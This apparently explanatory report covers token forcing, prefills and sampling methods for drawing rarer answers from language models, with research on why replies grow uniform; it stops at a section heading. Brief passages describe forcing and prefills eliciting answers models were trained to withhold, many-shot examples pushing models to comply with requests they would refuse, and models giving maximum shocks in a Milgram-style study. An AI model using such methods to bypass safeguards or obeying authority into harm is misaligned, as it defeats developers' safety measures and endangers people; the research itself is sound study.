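# Coercive Interrogation of Language Models: Forcing Tokens to Elicit Answers That Continuation Prompts Miss

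## What forcing a token does to a model's output

A language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is. A chatbot writes a reply by repeating this computation, often hundreds of times. In coercive interrogation, the interrogator fixes some of the reply's words and the model writes the rest. The term comes from research on how models refuse requests. The fixed words may be the first word of the reply or a whole opening sentence, and the model continues from a beginning that it would rarely or never have produced by itself.

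The usual way to get more ideas from a model is a continuation prompt, such as "keep going" or "give me five more", which asks for more output without fixing any of it. The additions tend to resemble what is already there, so researchers fix a word in the output instead. This can bring out answers that the model could already give but hardly ever does, including, in some experiments, answers it was trained to withhold.

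### How a model generates text

A model works on tokens, which include words, parts of words, punctuation marks, and a special token that ends the text. At each step, it takes the user's prompt and whatever it has already written as input, and computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution.

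In a simplified example, a model receives the prompt "Suggest one thing to do on a rainy afternoon", and only five tokens can open its reply: "Read" with a probability of 0.6, "Watch" with 0.3, "Bake" with 0.09, "Build" with 0.009 and "Map" with 0.001. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them with tiny probabilities at any given step. A token's rank is its position when the tokens are ordered from most to least probable, so "Read" has rank 1 and "Map" has rank 5.

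The software that runs the model then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with rank 1. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "Bake" opens 9 replies in 100 on average. The software appends the token to the text, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. If the first token was "Build", the next is probably "a", and "blanket" and "fort" may follow. After "Bake", the likely tokens are different. These steps repeat until the software picks the token that ends the text.

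The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product with one factor for each token, a factorisation that *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) sets out formally:

P(reply) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(end | prompt, all tokens of the reply)

The vertical bar means "given". An unlikely first token lowers the probability of every reply that starts with it, however natural the rest is.

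### Forcing as conditioning

Token forcing replaces the software's pick at one or more steps. Someone decides that the first token will be "Build", the software appends it, and generation goes on as usual. The model's weights, which are the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same. The model now continues from

P(rest of the output | prompt, earlier output, forced token)

This is the same distribution the model would have used if it had sampled "Build" by chance, because the input contains the token but no record of how it got there. One could collect the same replies by sampling many thousands of times and keeping only those that begin with "Build". Statisticians call this conditioning, and forcing does it without the discarded samples. The two methods are equivalent only if everything before the forced token is also text the model would have had in its input. Many current models write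 out reasoning before they reply, so forcing the reply's first token without that reasoning gives such a model an input that ordinary use might never produce.

The effect on answers follows from a sum over all possible first tokens v:

P(answer) = Σ P(v | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, v)

Suppose the answer of interest is a blanket fort. The model begins its reply with "Read" with probability 0.6, "Watch" with probability 0.3 and "Build" with probability 0.009. It then reaches the fort with probability 0.002 after "Read" (read a book in a blanket fort), 0.003 after "Watch" and 0.7 after "Build", but never after "Bake" or "Map". The answer's natural probability, which is the probability that the model produces it with nothing forced, is 0.6 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.003 + 0.009 × 0.7 = 0.0084. The fort therefore appears in fewer than one reply in a hundred, even though it is the usual answer after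 "Build", and three quarters of its natural probability comes from replies that begin that way. Forcing "Build" sets the probability of that first token to 1 and of all others to 0, which raises the fort's probability to 0.7. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.009 afterwards recovers the 0.0063 that "Build" contributes to the natural probability.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied the same kind of sum at every position of a reply. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer a question and recorded the most likely alternatives at each token. They restarted generation many times from each alternative and weighted the final answers by that alternative's probability. They expected most tokens to affect only the wording, but found that some were forks, where the choice of token changed the final answer. In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin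 Tunney, was the leading outcome until the 34th token, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong one, Mia Sara. Forks also appeared in unexpected places, such as punctuation marks and spaces. They used only alternatives that the model was fairly likely to sample, because they wanted to measure its uncertainty, whereas coercive interrogation also uses unlikely ones.

Forcing an opening that a model seldom uses can reveal a well-supported answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked PaLM-2 Large, a Google model without assistant training, whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer, "odd". They then forced each of the ten highest-ranked first tokens in turn and let greedy decoding finish every reply. The fourth-ranked token led to "1964, an even year", and the eighth-ranked to a full sentence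 with the same content. For each reply, they also measured the gap between the probabilities of the top two candidates, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The gap was 0.117 on the greedy path, against 0.949 and 0.978 on the two paths that named the year first, where having "1964" in the text left almost no probability for the wrong answer.

The other forced openings were much less useful. The second- and third-ranked tokens produced a bare "Even" and a bare "Odd", each with a gap of about 0.2, so forcing alone gave both answers and no way to choose between them. Wang and Zhou chose by the size of the gap, which raised accuracy on birth-year questions about celebrities from 57 to 95 percent. On a set of school mathematics problems, they also compared ten forced openings with the most common answer from ten ordinary samples. The forced openings reached 63.2 percent accuracy, against 40.6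 percent for sampling. Sampling did worse because the model nearly always started with a direct answer, so the ten samples had little variety in their first token.

The effect also depends on the forced token's position and rank. Wang and Zhou got the most varied outputs by branching at the first token. Branching later seldom corrected a reply to a mathematics problem that had opened with a wrong number, though a branch halfway through could still work on the birth-year questions. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026), which extends Wang and Zhou's method to questions without a fixed answer format, reports that candidates of neighbouring rank often lead to clusters of very similar wrong reasoning, so it spaces the forced ranks out along the Fibonacci numbers.

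### Five openings, a hundred samples

Forcing has a larger advantage over repeated sampling when the openings are rarer. An opening with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^100 chance of appearing at least once in 100 independent samples. "Read", "Watch" and "Bake" are practically certain to appear, while "Build" has about a 60 percent chance and "Map" has under 10 percent. On average, 100 samples include about 3.7 of the five openings, and they include all five only about 6 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of seeing "Map" would require some 3,000 samples, whereas forcing each opening once produces all five in five replies.

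Users who want more variety usually raise the temperature, a setting that reshapes each next-token distribution before the software samples from it. The formula, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives it, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one:

P_T(v) = P(v)^(1/T) / Σ P(u)^(1/T), where u runs over all candidates

At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Towards 0 nearly all the probability moves to the top token, which amounts to greedy decoding, and above 1 the distribution flattens and *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) notes the consequence: lower-ranked tokens come up more often. At a temperature of 2 each probability becomes its square root before the rescaling. The five openings then look like this:

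| Rank | Opening | Probability at temperature 1 | Chance of appearing in 100 samples | Probability at temperature 2 | Chance of appearing in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | 0.600 | over 99.9% | 0.443 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | Watch | 0.300 | over 99.9% | 0.313 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | Bake | 0.090 | over 99.9% | 0.172 | over 99.9% |
| 4 | Build | 0.009 | 59.5% | 0.054 | 99.6% |
| 5 | Map | 0.001 | 9.5% | 0.018 | 83.9% |

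The expected number of different openings rises from 3.7 to 4.8. A high temperature does nearly as well as forcing when judged by the first token alone, if drawing the hundred samples is practical.

Raising the temperature also flattens the distribution at every later token, which can derail the reply. Suppose that at some position one token makes sense and has a probability of 0.99, while 100 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. At a temperature of 2, the sensible token's probability drops to about 0.5. Over twenty such positions, the chance of picking the sensible token every time falls from 82 percent to roughly one in a million. These numbers are invented, but *Top-H Decoding* (2025) describes high-temperature output as incoherent or contradictory. Forcing the first token overrides the model's choice only at that position. The model computes all later distributions as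 usual, so in this example the chance would stay at 82 percent. Raising the temperature for the first token alone would also avoid the damage, but the setting usually applies to the whole reply.

Sampling software often cuts off the tail of the distribution to avoid stray tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, "Read", "Watch" and "Bake" stay in the set, while "Build" and "Map" get a probability of zero and never appear, however many samples are drawn.

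*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* distinguishes using temperature to flatten each next-token distribution separately from using it to flatten the distribution over complete replies. In theory, the second method tends to keep the text fluent, because a reply with twenty stray tokens starts with such a low probability that flattening raises it only a little. But drawing exact samples from that flattened distribution would require summing over every possible text, which no computer can do, so practical systems have to approximate it.

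### Three forms of forcing and the access they need

Wang and Zhou's experiment is an example of choosing a lower-ranked candidate, which requires a ranked list of candidates and a way to continue from the chosen one. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, has both. Commercial interfaces provide less. According to *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, the interface returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely candidates at each position, and support varies, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quote an error message that token probabilities are not supported for reasoning models, although some of them did get probabilities from GPT-5.1.

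A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's own reply or reasoning, for the model to continue. Tests of language models often read the answer to a multiple-choice question from the first token, but a model may begin with "I believe the answer is…", or with an "A" that is the indefinite article. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) addressed this by starting the reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:". The model treats the phrase as its own earlier output, so the natural next token is a letter. Prefilling requires only inserting text and reading sampled text, without token ranks or probabilities. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore class it as a black-box technique, one that works without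 access to the model's internal states.

The drawback of a prefill is that the probability of the model writing it on its own is usually unknown and can be very small. The probabilities of the inserted tokens multiply, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each make an opening that the model would write once in ten billion replies.

Even this simple form works only if the provider allows it. Anthropic used to recommend it to developers, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, as a way to skip preambles and enforce formats. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 now return an error when a request includes a prefill, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept one. Sonnet 5.5 also rejects temperature settings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list 30 November 2026 as the retirement date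 for Sonnet 4.5 and warn that prefills can fail on the new Haiku 5.5. Some other companies' models still accept prefills. *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, part of the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that gives many companies' models a common interface, shows DeepSeek's chat model accepting one.

Barring the top candidates fixes what the next token may not be and leaves the rest to the model. The software sets the logits of the barred tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero, and rescales what remains. With "Read" and "Watch" barred, "Bake" goes from 0.09 to 0.9, "Build" to 0.09 and "Map" to 0.01. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, who use barring as a stress test, measure how far it pushes a model off its course by what they call injected surprisal:

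ΔS = log₂ P(top candidate) − log₂ P(token taken instead)

Both probabilities come from the distribution before the barring. The measure is about 2.7 bits for moving from "Read" to "Bake" and about 9.2 bits for moving from "Read" to "Map". It also applies to a lower-ranked token that someone has chosen directly. Kamijo and colleagues bar tokens only where a new word begins, because barring them mid-word leaves the model with broken spellings. When they tried barring tokens mid-word, the share of mathematics problems that Google's Gemma 3 12B solved fell to 1 percent, compared with 81 percent under a much stronger push at the starts of words.

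Barring tokens this way requires the full set of logits at every step, which in practice means using an open-weight model. For models that support it, OpenAI's API offers a cruder control that adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's logit. A value of −100 should ban the token, and 100 should make it the only choice. However, the user has to name the tokens in advance, and the adjustment applies to the whole reply, so banning "Read" as an opening also keeps that token out of every later sentence.

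### Instructions and internal edits

Forcing a token sets the start of a model's output directly, while an instruction in the prompt only shifts the next-token distribution. The shift is often large, but the software still picks the first token from the resulting distribution. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) told six models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a single letter, then compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the written answer. For Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, the two differed on 51.4 percent of questions, partly because it opened with pleasantries or declined to answer. The models that followed instructions better still showed mismatches of around 10 percent. Newer models follow instructions more closely, but an instruction still doesn't fix the first token.

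Cappelletti and colleagues compared explicit instructions with prefills on eight models and 14 sets of questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.1 to 63.7 percent, while the prefill raised it to 68.4. For Mistral Nemo 12B, the instruction lowered the score from 65.1 to 58.1, while the prefill raised it slightly to 66.0. But on a reading test, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored higher with the instruction (77.5 percent) than with the prefill (73.4). This is a fair comparison of two ways to get a usable answer letter, but it does not isolate the effect of one forced token, since the prefilled phrase also changes the context in which the model answers.

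The same distinction appears in Anthropic's advice to developers whose prefills no longer work. Anthropic tells them to quote the last words of an interrupted reply in a user message and ask the model to continue from there. The words are then a quotation in the prompt, so the model can rephrase them, comment on them or start again, which is a problem for someone trying to find out what follows a particular opening.

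Researchers with full access to a model can also intervene directly on its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They can delete or alter some of these numbers, for example along a direction associated with a particular concept. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) tests common techniques of this kind by generating the sentence that the same model would have produced after the intervention, with the same random draws, and finds considerable unwanted side effects. A forced token also changes the activations, but only as any other text in its place would, and the entire intervention is visible in the transcript.

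## Why asking a model to keep going brings more of the same

A user can get more answers from a model with ordinary prompts in two ways. The first is to ask the same question again in a new conversation. The model then has no record of its earlier answers, and every run samples from the same distribution, P(answer | prompt). The second is to stay in the conversation and send a continuation prompt such as "give me another". The earlier answers are then part of the input, so the model can avoid repeating them, but it may also copy their form, theme and level of detail.

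Most measurements of sameness come from fresh runs, so they are only indirect evidence about continuation prompts.

### Asking the same question afresh

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) drew ten fresh replies from each of 20 models to each of 1,100 prompts with many good answers, such as a request for a riddle. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two replies counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counted as the same story. The counts are approximate because the classifier that made them agreed with human judgement on 79 percent of test pairs.

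On average, ten replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o contained 2.88 different answers, and ten from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 1.76. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five replies to a question about the best car to buy in 2023, whereas eight of the researchers each named a different car. Small models varied more, with Llama 3.2 1B giving 6.74 different answers and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B giving 3.20. But many of the small model's answers were poor, and it scored lower than GPT-4o (2.81 against 3.27 out of 10) on a measure that counts only new answers and weights them by quality.

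Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar replies were within and between models. They took 100 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot and sampled 50 fresh replies to each from every model. They compared the replies using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, with a similarity score that approaches 1 for texts with nearly the same content. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to one query was above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and a plot of the results showed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

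In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of this work with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Within-model similarity averaged 0.805, so the measurement replicated, but they dispute what it means. Jiang and colleagues' only point of reference was the similarity of replies to unrelated prompts, about 0.11, and almost any two texts on the same topic would score higher than that. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, the median was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real concentration remains, but much of the score comes from answering the same question.

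They also had a model label what each of their 750 time metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of replies, a sculptor in 18.4 percent, a pickpocket in 16.4 percent and a weaver in 13.6 percent. The other 33 comparisons were rarer. Of the 37 comparisons in total, 26 appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 replies that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river, so ten replies drawn at random from that group would all use it about one time in five. The models can evidently produce the rarer comparisons, but they seldom do when they give a single answer.

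The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither team collected a usable set of human replies to the same prompts. Other comparisons with people suggest a real difference. One is NoveltyBench's comparison with eight researchers. Another is an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, where models' answers to standard creativity tasks, such as finding new uses for common objects, resembled each other significantly more than people's answers did.

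### Asking for more in one conversation

Keeping the earlier answers in view does help, and for some tasks it helps a lot. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested both situations on models that included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each topic, a model wrote 30 pieces, either in fresh runs or over successive turns of a conversation ("Tell another joke about coffee"). They also tried asking for lists of five, with and without a probability next to each item. The diversity score is 100 percent minus the average similarity of the pieces:

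| Method | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| "Tell another" in one conversation | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| Lists of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Lists of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The continuation prompt nearly doubled the diversity of jokes but added only a few points for poems and stories, possibly because a new joke needs a new punchline, while a new poem can keep the mood and imagery of the last one. This cannot be confirmed from the scores, which do not separate content from form. The poems and stories were also all continuations of a given text, which keeps them similar whatever the method.

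Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) studied much longer conversations in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*. They asked GPT-4, then a leading model, for new products that college students could buy for under $50. In one experiment, GPT-4 produced about 1,200 ideas in a single conversation, 30 at a time, with all the earlier ideas still in its input. The researchers compared each idea with every previous one and counted it as a repeat if the similarity was 0.8 or more.

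With a basic prompt, 13.8 percent of the ideas were repeats. That rate suggests the prompt could yield about 3,700 different ideas in total, by the same logic ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a pond from how often they recatch marked ones. A second prompt had GPT-4 list short titles, make them bolder and more different, and then write descriptions. This raised the estimate to about 4,700. The second prompt's advantage was largest between 100 and 500 ideas and had disappeared by about 800.

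The threshold behind the 13.8 percent repeat rate for 1,200 ideas was lenient enough to count close variants as different ideas. A gel seat cushion and a memory-foam seat cushion, with a similarity of 0.74, counted as two ideas, even though Meincke and colleagues called the pair almost identical. The figure of 3,700 is therefore closer to a count of product descriptions than of concepts. In shorter sessions of 100 ideas, the ideas GPT-4 generated with the basic prompt had an average similarity of 0.377, compared with 0.243 for ideas from Wharton students. The students had an advantage because their pool combined the work of people who had thought separately.

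### Post-training and typical answers

The best-supported cause of sameness is post-training, which turns a model first trained to predict text into an assistant. It affects both fresh runs and continuations. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared five small open-weight models before and after post-training. Each version wrote 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts. For every model, stories written for the same prompt were less diverse after post-training on every measure the paper used.

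The developers of two of the models, both from the OLMo family, had also published the intermediate versions. The largest drop in diversity came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the one that raters preferred. The formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat typically reduced diversity further. This is good experimental evidence because it compares the same model at successive stages of training, though all five models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

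Other kinds of post-training need not have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, does not inherently narrow the output. Depending on the model and data, the output can even be too varied. The paper also reports that training on preferences reduces diversity.

Why would preferences do this? *Verbalized Sampling* attributes it to typicality bias, a tendency of the people who rate replies to favour familiar-sounding text. The proposed model of a rating is

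r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, r_true is how useful the reply really is, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave the reply before post-training, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical text. To estimate it, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. The two replies in each pair had the same score for correctness, and the question was whether the more probable one got a higher score for overall helpfulness. It tended to. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one model supplying the probabilities and 0.65 with another, with a margin of 0.07 in both cases.

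Preference training then looks for replies with high ratings, while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its earlier self. Among replies that are equally useful, the best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, but on complete replies instead of single tokens.

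Suppose the five openings from the rainy-afternoon example were complete suggestions of equal merit, and α and β were equal, so that γ is 2. The probability of "Read" would rise from 60 to 79 percent, and that of "Build" would fall from 0.9 to about 0.02 percent. A user asking afresh each time would need about 5,700 replies on average to get "Build", up from about 110.

The ratings show the bias, but how much of the sameness it causes is less certain. Of two equally correct replies, the one with more familiar wording may be clearer, and so partly deserve its higher rating. The estimates of α also use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 cannot be used in it directly. The link from biased ratings to a narrower model is a derivation that fits what Peeperkorn and colleagues measured, but a direct test would require training the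 same model on ratings with and without the bias. Jiang and colleagues do not settle why different models give similar replies, but the possible causes they list include training data, post-training, memorisation and contamination with other models' output.

### Copying and self-reinforcement

Earlier answers in a conversation might narrow later ones. Post-training doesn't explain this, and the usual suggestion is that the model copies patterns in its input. Language models learn to continue text, and a text with four items of one kind usually continues with a fifth of the same kind.

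The Wharton experiments offer at most weak support, because the prompts differed in more than the examples they contained. When the prompt included successful ideas from earlier research, GPT-4's ideas had an average similarity of 0.403, compared with 0.377 for the basic prompt. Giving GPT-4 the similarity scores of existing ideas produced the most uniform ideas of all 35 prompting strategies, at 0.432. With pools of this size, Meincke and colleagues considered differences of about 0.01 statistically significant.

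Stronger evidence of copying comes from another kind of behaviour. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) reviews 2024 experiments by Anil and colleagues in which models followed the pattern of example conversations placed in their input. With more examples, the models complied more often, even with requests they would otherwise have refused.

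Pihlakas and Dagohoy put 11 models in the role of the teacher in Stanley Milgram's obedience study, where an authority figure tells the teacher to give increasingly strong electric shocks. Most models reached or approached the strongest shock. The researchers hypothesise that a model continues its recent actions because they are in its input, whether or not they still make sense, but pressure from the authority figure could produce the same behaviour. Experiments show that models copy patterns from their input, but it remains conjecture that this is why a tenth idea resembles the first nine.

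Self-reinforcement is the stronger claim that each repetition makes the next one more likely. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) describes a range of such failures within a single output, from open looping to a gradual loss of diversity. Pihlakas and Dagohoy also cite 2026 work by Jakkli and colleagues, who let two copies of the same model talk to each other without a task. The conversations reliably ended in repetitive loops, which differed from model to model. Text can clearly become repetitive without anyone asking for it, but it is unknown whether a milder form of this narrows an ordinary brainstorming session.

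The Wharton results are consistent with both self-reinforcement and a limited stock of ideas running out. As the conversation went on, new ideas became more similar to their closest predecessors, as self-reinforcement would predict. But repeats also become more common when someone draws numbered balls from a bag and puts each one back, even though no draw affects the next. Meincke and colleagues attribute their results to the limited stock.

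### Where "give me another" works

Some evidence contradicts the idea that continuation prompts bring more of the same. In a second experiment, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues gave 100 prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro. After each answer they asked for a different one, with all the earlier answers still in the conversation. Over eight answers, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers' answers, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro outscored the researchers on the measure that combines novelty and quality. Rewording the question for each fresh run helped only slightly, as did a standing instruction to give every user a unique answer.

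Part of this success probably comes from the questions, some of which asked for an item from a known set, such as an African capital or a Fields Medal winner. Each earlier answer rules out one item and leaves the rest of the set available.

On questions like these, a plain prompt can get close to a full list, which leaves very little for a forced token to add. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured coverage, the share of the possible answers that a set of outputs contains, on simple questions. When the prompt asked for all the answers, the first 100 answers covered 92.4 percent for Llama 8B and 92.8 percent for GPT-4o.

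The NoveltyBench result is harder to interpret for riddles, stories and product ideas, which have no such list. Eight answers is a short series compared with the Wharton conversations. The eight researchers all worked or studied at one institution, so their answers probably understate how much people in general would vary. The counting method also matters, because eight riddles built in the same way would probably count as eight answers if their solutions differed. The experiment shows that continuation prompts are good at preventing repeated answers, but it gives much less evidence about whether they lead to a different kind of answer.

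### Prompts that ask for variety

A user can also tell the model what to avoid. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. One told the model to consider what most language models would write and choose something else, and another told it to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea from 48 percent of the replies they could classify to about 34 percent.

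The number of ideas hardly changed. Measured as the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, it was 3.34 for the plain request and just under 4 for both of these rewordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the poet prompt, an embedding-based measure of variety across all the models rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The replies differed much more in wording than in ideas, so using the embeddings alone would have overestimated the gain. The count of ideas is also uncertain, because the share of replies that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled, from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent.

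In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write sets of 150 stories, slogans or unusual uses for everyday objects. Asking for a reply that would "stand out from other responses" raised the average distance between replies by 0.04 to 0.06, where identical texts have a distance of 0. The replies took only about 10 percent more tokens, and automatic quality scores also rose.

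Results were better when the model first proposed five broad directions and then divided the 150 replies among them. Combining the two methods gave the best balance of diversity, quality and cost. Showing the model one of its earlier replies and asking for something different also worked well, but required generating a first set of replies to avoid. This last result limits the case for copying as an explanation, since an earlier answer in the input can make the next one more different if the instruction is explicit.

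*Verbalized Sampling* prompts a model for several answers and a probability for each, as in "Tell 5 jokes about coffee with their probabilities". The rationale is that a model tends to give the most typical reply to a request, which is one particular joke when the request is for a single joke, but a varied set when it is for a distribution. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from fresh runs.

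Much of that gain comes from simply asking for a list, as the table above shows. On a diversity scale from 1 to 4, human raters gave jokes from plain lists 2.93 and jokes from lists with probabilities 3.01. The difference was larger for poems, which scored 2.07 and 2.39. Asking for probabilities did not help on the simple questions in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. With the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, 100 answers covered 89.3 percent for Llama 8B and 77.6 percent for GPT-4o, and the plain request for all answers covered more for both models.

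The model also writes the probabilities in such a list as text, and they can be far from an answer's natural probability. *Verbalized Sampling* illustrates the method with a model that told the same coffee joke in five fresh runs. Asked for five jokes with probabilities, the model gave five others, with probabilities that added up to 0.62. If these had been the natural probabilities for a fresh request, there would have been less than a 1 percent chance of all five runs missing all five jokes. The mismatch is expected because the method aims to recover the distribution from before post-training, but it means that a user cannot treat a stated probability of 0.07 as the rate at which the assistant would tell that joke in response to a fresh request.

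Like any instruction, these prompts only change the probabilities of the next token, so an opening that remains unlikely will rarely appear unless someone forces it.

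## Forcing random openings to widen a set of answers

Choosing forced openings by hand limits the results to what the user can already think of, and taking them in order from the model's own ranking requires token probabilities, which many providers don't return. Luo, King and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, instead draw the openings at random. They designed their method, Recoding-Decoding, for people on long searches for a research topic, a company name or a wedding dress, who want to see a wide range of options before they decide what they like.

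For example, they asked Llama 2 for book topics on 18th-century world history. The top-ranked first tokens, such as "The" and "Age", led to the Enlightenment and other European topics. They found "Asia", "African" and "Russian" between the 300th and 2,000th ranks. These tokens lead away from Europe, although "Second" led to the Second Sino-Japanese War, a 20th-century conflict.

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) removed the first token from each reply and found that the meaning of the remaining text still depended on that token. On school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model was about as accurate after its 20th most likely opening as after its most likely one, so an unlikely opening need not lead to a worse answer. *Moir* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which an assistant model from the OLMo family generated text without any prompt. Over 52 percent of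 the texts began with the marker that opens an assistant's turn. Placing one random token in front reduced the share of the most common first token to 0.66 percent.

### A random noun and a three-letter stem

Recoding-Decoding builds a reply one sentence at a time:

1. The software draws a noun at random from the 2,000 most common English nouns and puts it before the user's prompt, in a phrase such as "Related to SKY".
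2. It draws a word from the 5,000 most common English words and keeps the first three letters. This stem goes at the end of the input, as the start of the next sentence.
3. The model completes the sentence under the provider's default settings.
4. The software adds the sentence, stem included, to the reply and discards the noun. It draws a new noun and a new stem for the next sentence, and stops when the reply reaches a length limit.
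5. A second request to a model corrects the grammar of the result.

In Luo and colleagues' example, the user's prompt asks for a world history book topic without mentioning Tibet or the sky, the noun is SKY and the stem is "Tib". The model completes the stem as "Tibetan sky burials", a funeral practice. With FOOD and "Pas", the same prompt can lead to "Pasta and the silk road". Few words begin with "Tib", so the stem shifts most of the next-token distribution towards Tibet, and the noun then makes a topic connected with the sky more likely.

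Most stems are less restrictive. In the paper's *Supplementary Appendix*, Luo and colleagues took 50 of their 1,450 stems and generated ten completions from each for five design and brainstorming prompts. On average, the ten completions fell into about seven or eight groups of similar ideas. "Fla", which can become flag, flame or flamenco, produced nine or ten groups, while "Dna" and "Cin" produced between two and five.

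Only the stem is a forced token. The noun changes the prompt, so the model samples from

P(sentence | noun, prompt, earlier sentences, stem)

Forcing only the stem would be the same as conditioning the model's ordinary output on that stem. The full method also puts a noun in the prompt that an ordinary prompt does not contain, so a user cannot work back from its output to how likely an idea would be under an ordinary prompt.

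### Imitating completion in a chat

The third step requires an interface that continues whatever text it receives. Most current models are available only through chat interfaces, which mark each piece of text as coming from the user or the assistant. A chat model often mistakes a stray "Tib" at the end of a user's message for a typing error. Luo and colleagues avoid this with a standing instruction to simulate a completion interface and complete the next sentence. The user's message then contains the noun phrase, the prompt and the stem.

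Because this is an instruction, the model can follow it loosely. GPT-5.1 tended to repeat the stem before writing the full word, as in "Tem- Temporary youth hub float", an idea for a parade. Gemini 3 wrote "Deacorate a giant wicker basket", where the stem, apparently "Dea", seems to have affected the spelling more than the idea. The GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 results below all come from this imitation, so they are evidence for random openings in general but only indirect evidence for token forcing.

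GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-3 offer both kinds of interface, which allowed a direct comparison. On both models, the imitation produced many more distinct ideas than ordinary decoding, and real completion produced even more.

The grammar step also corrects more than grammar, because its prompt tells the model to leave fluent English alone but fix anything nonsensical. One raw reply from GPT-3.5 included "Incorporate Aneumen structures for an industrial feel", which the corrector turned into "Incorporate industrial structures for modernity". Luo and colleagues consider the meaning unchanged, but in interpreting a garbled line like this, the corrector writes part of the idea. The newer models' replies needed much lighter repairs.

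### Nineteen battlefields and 1,307

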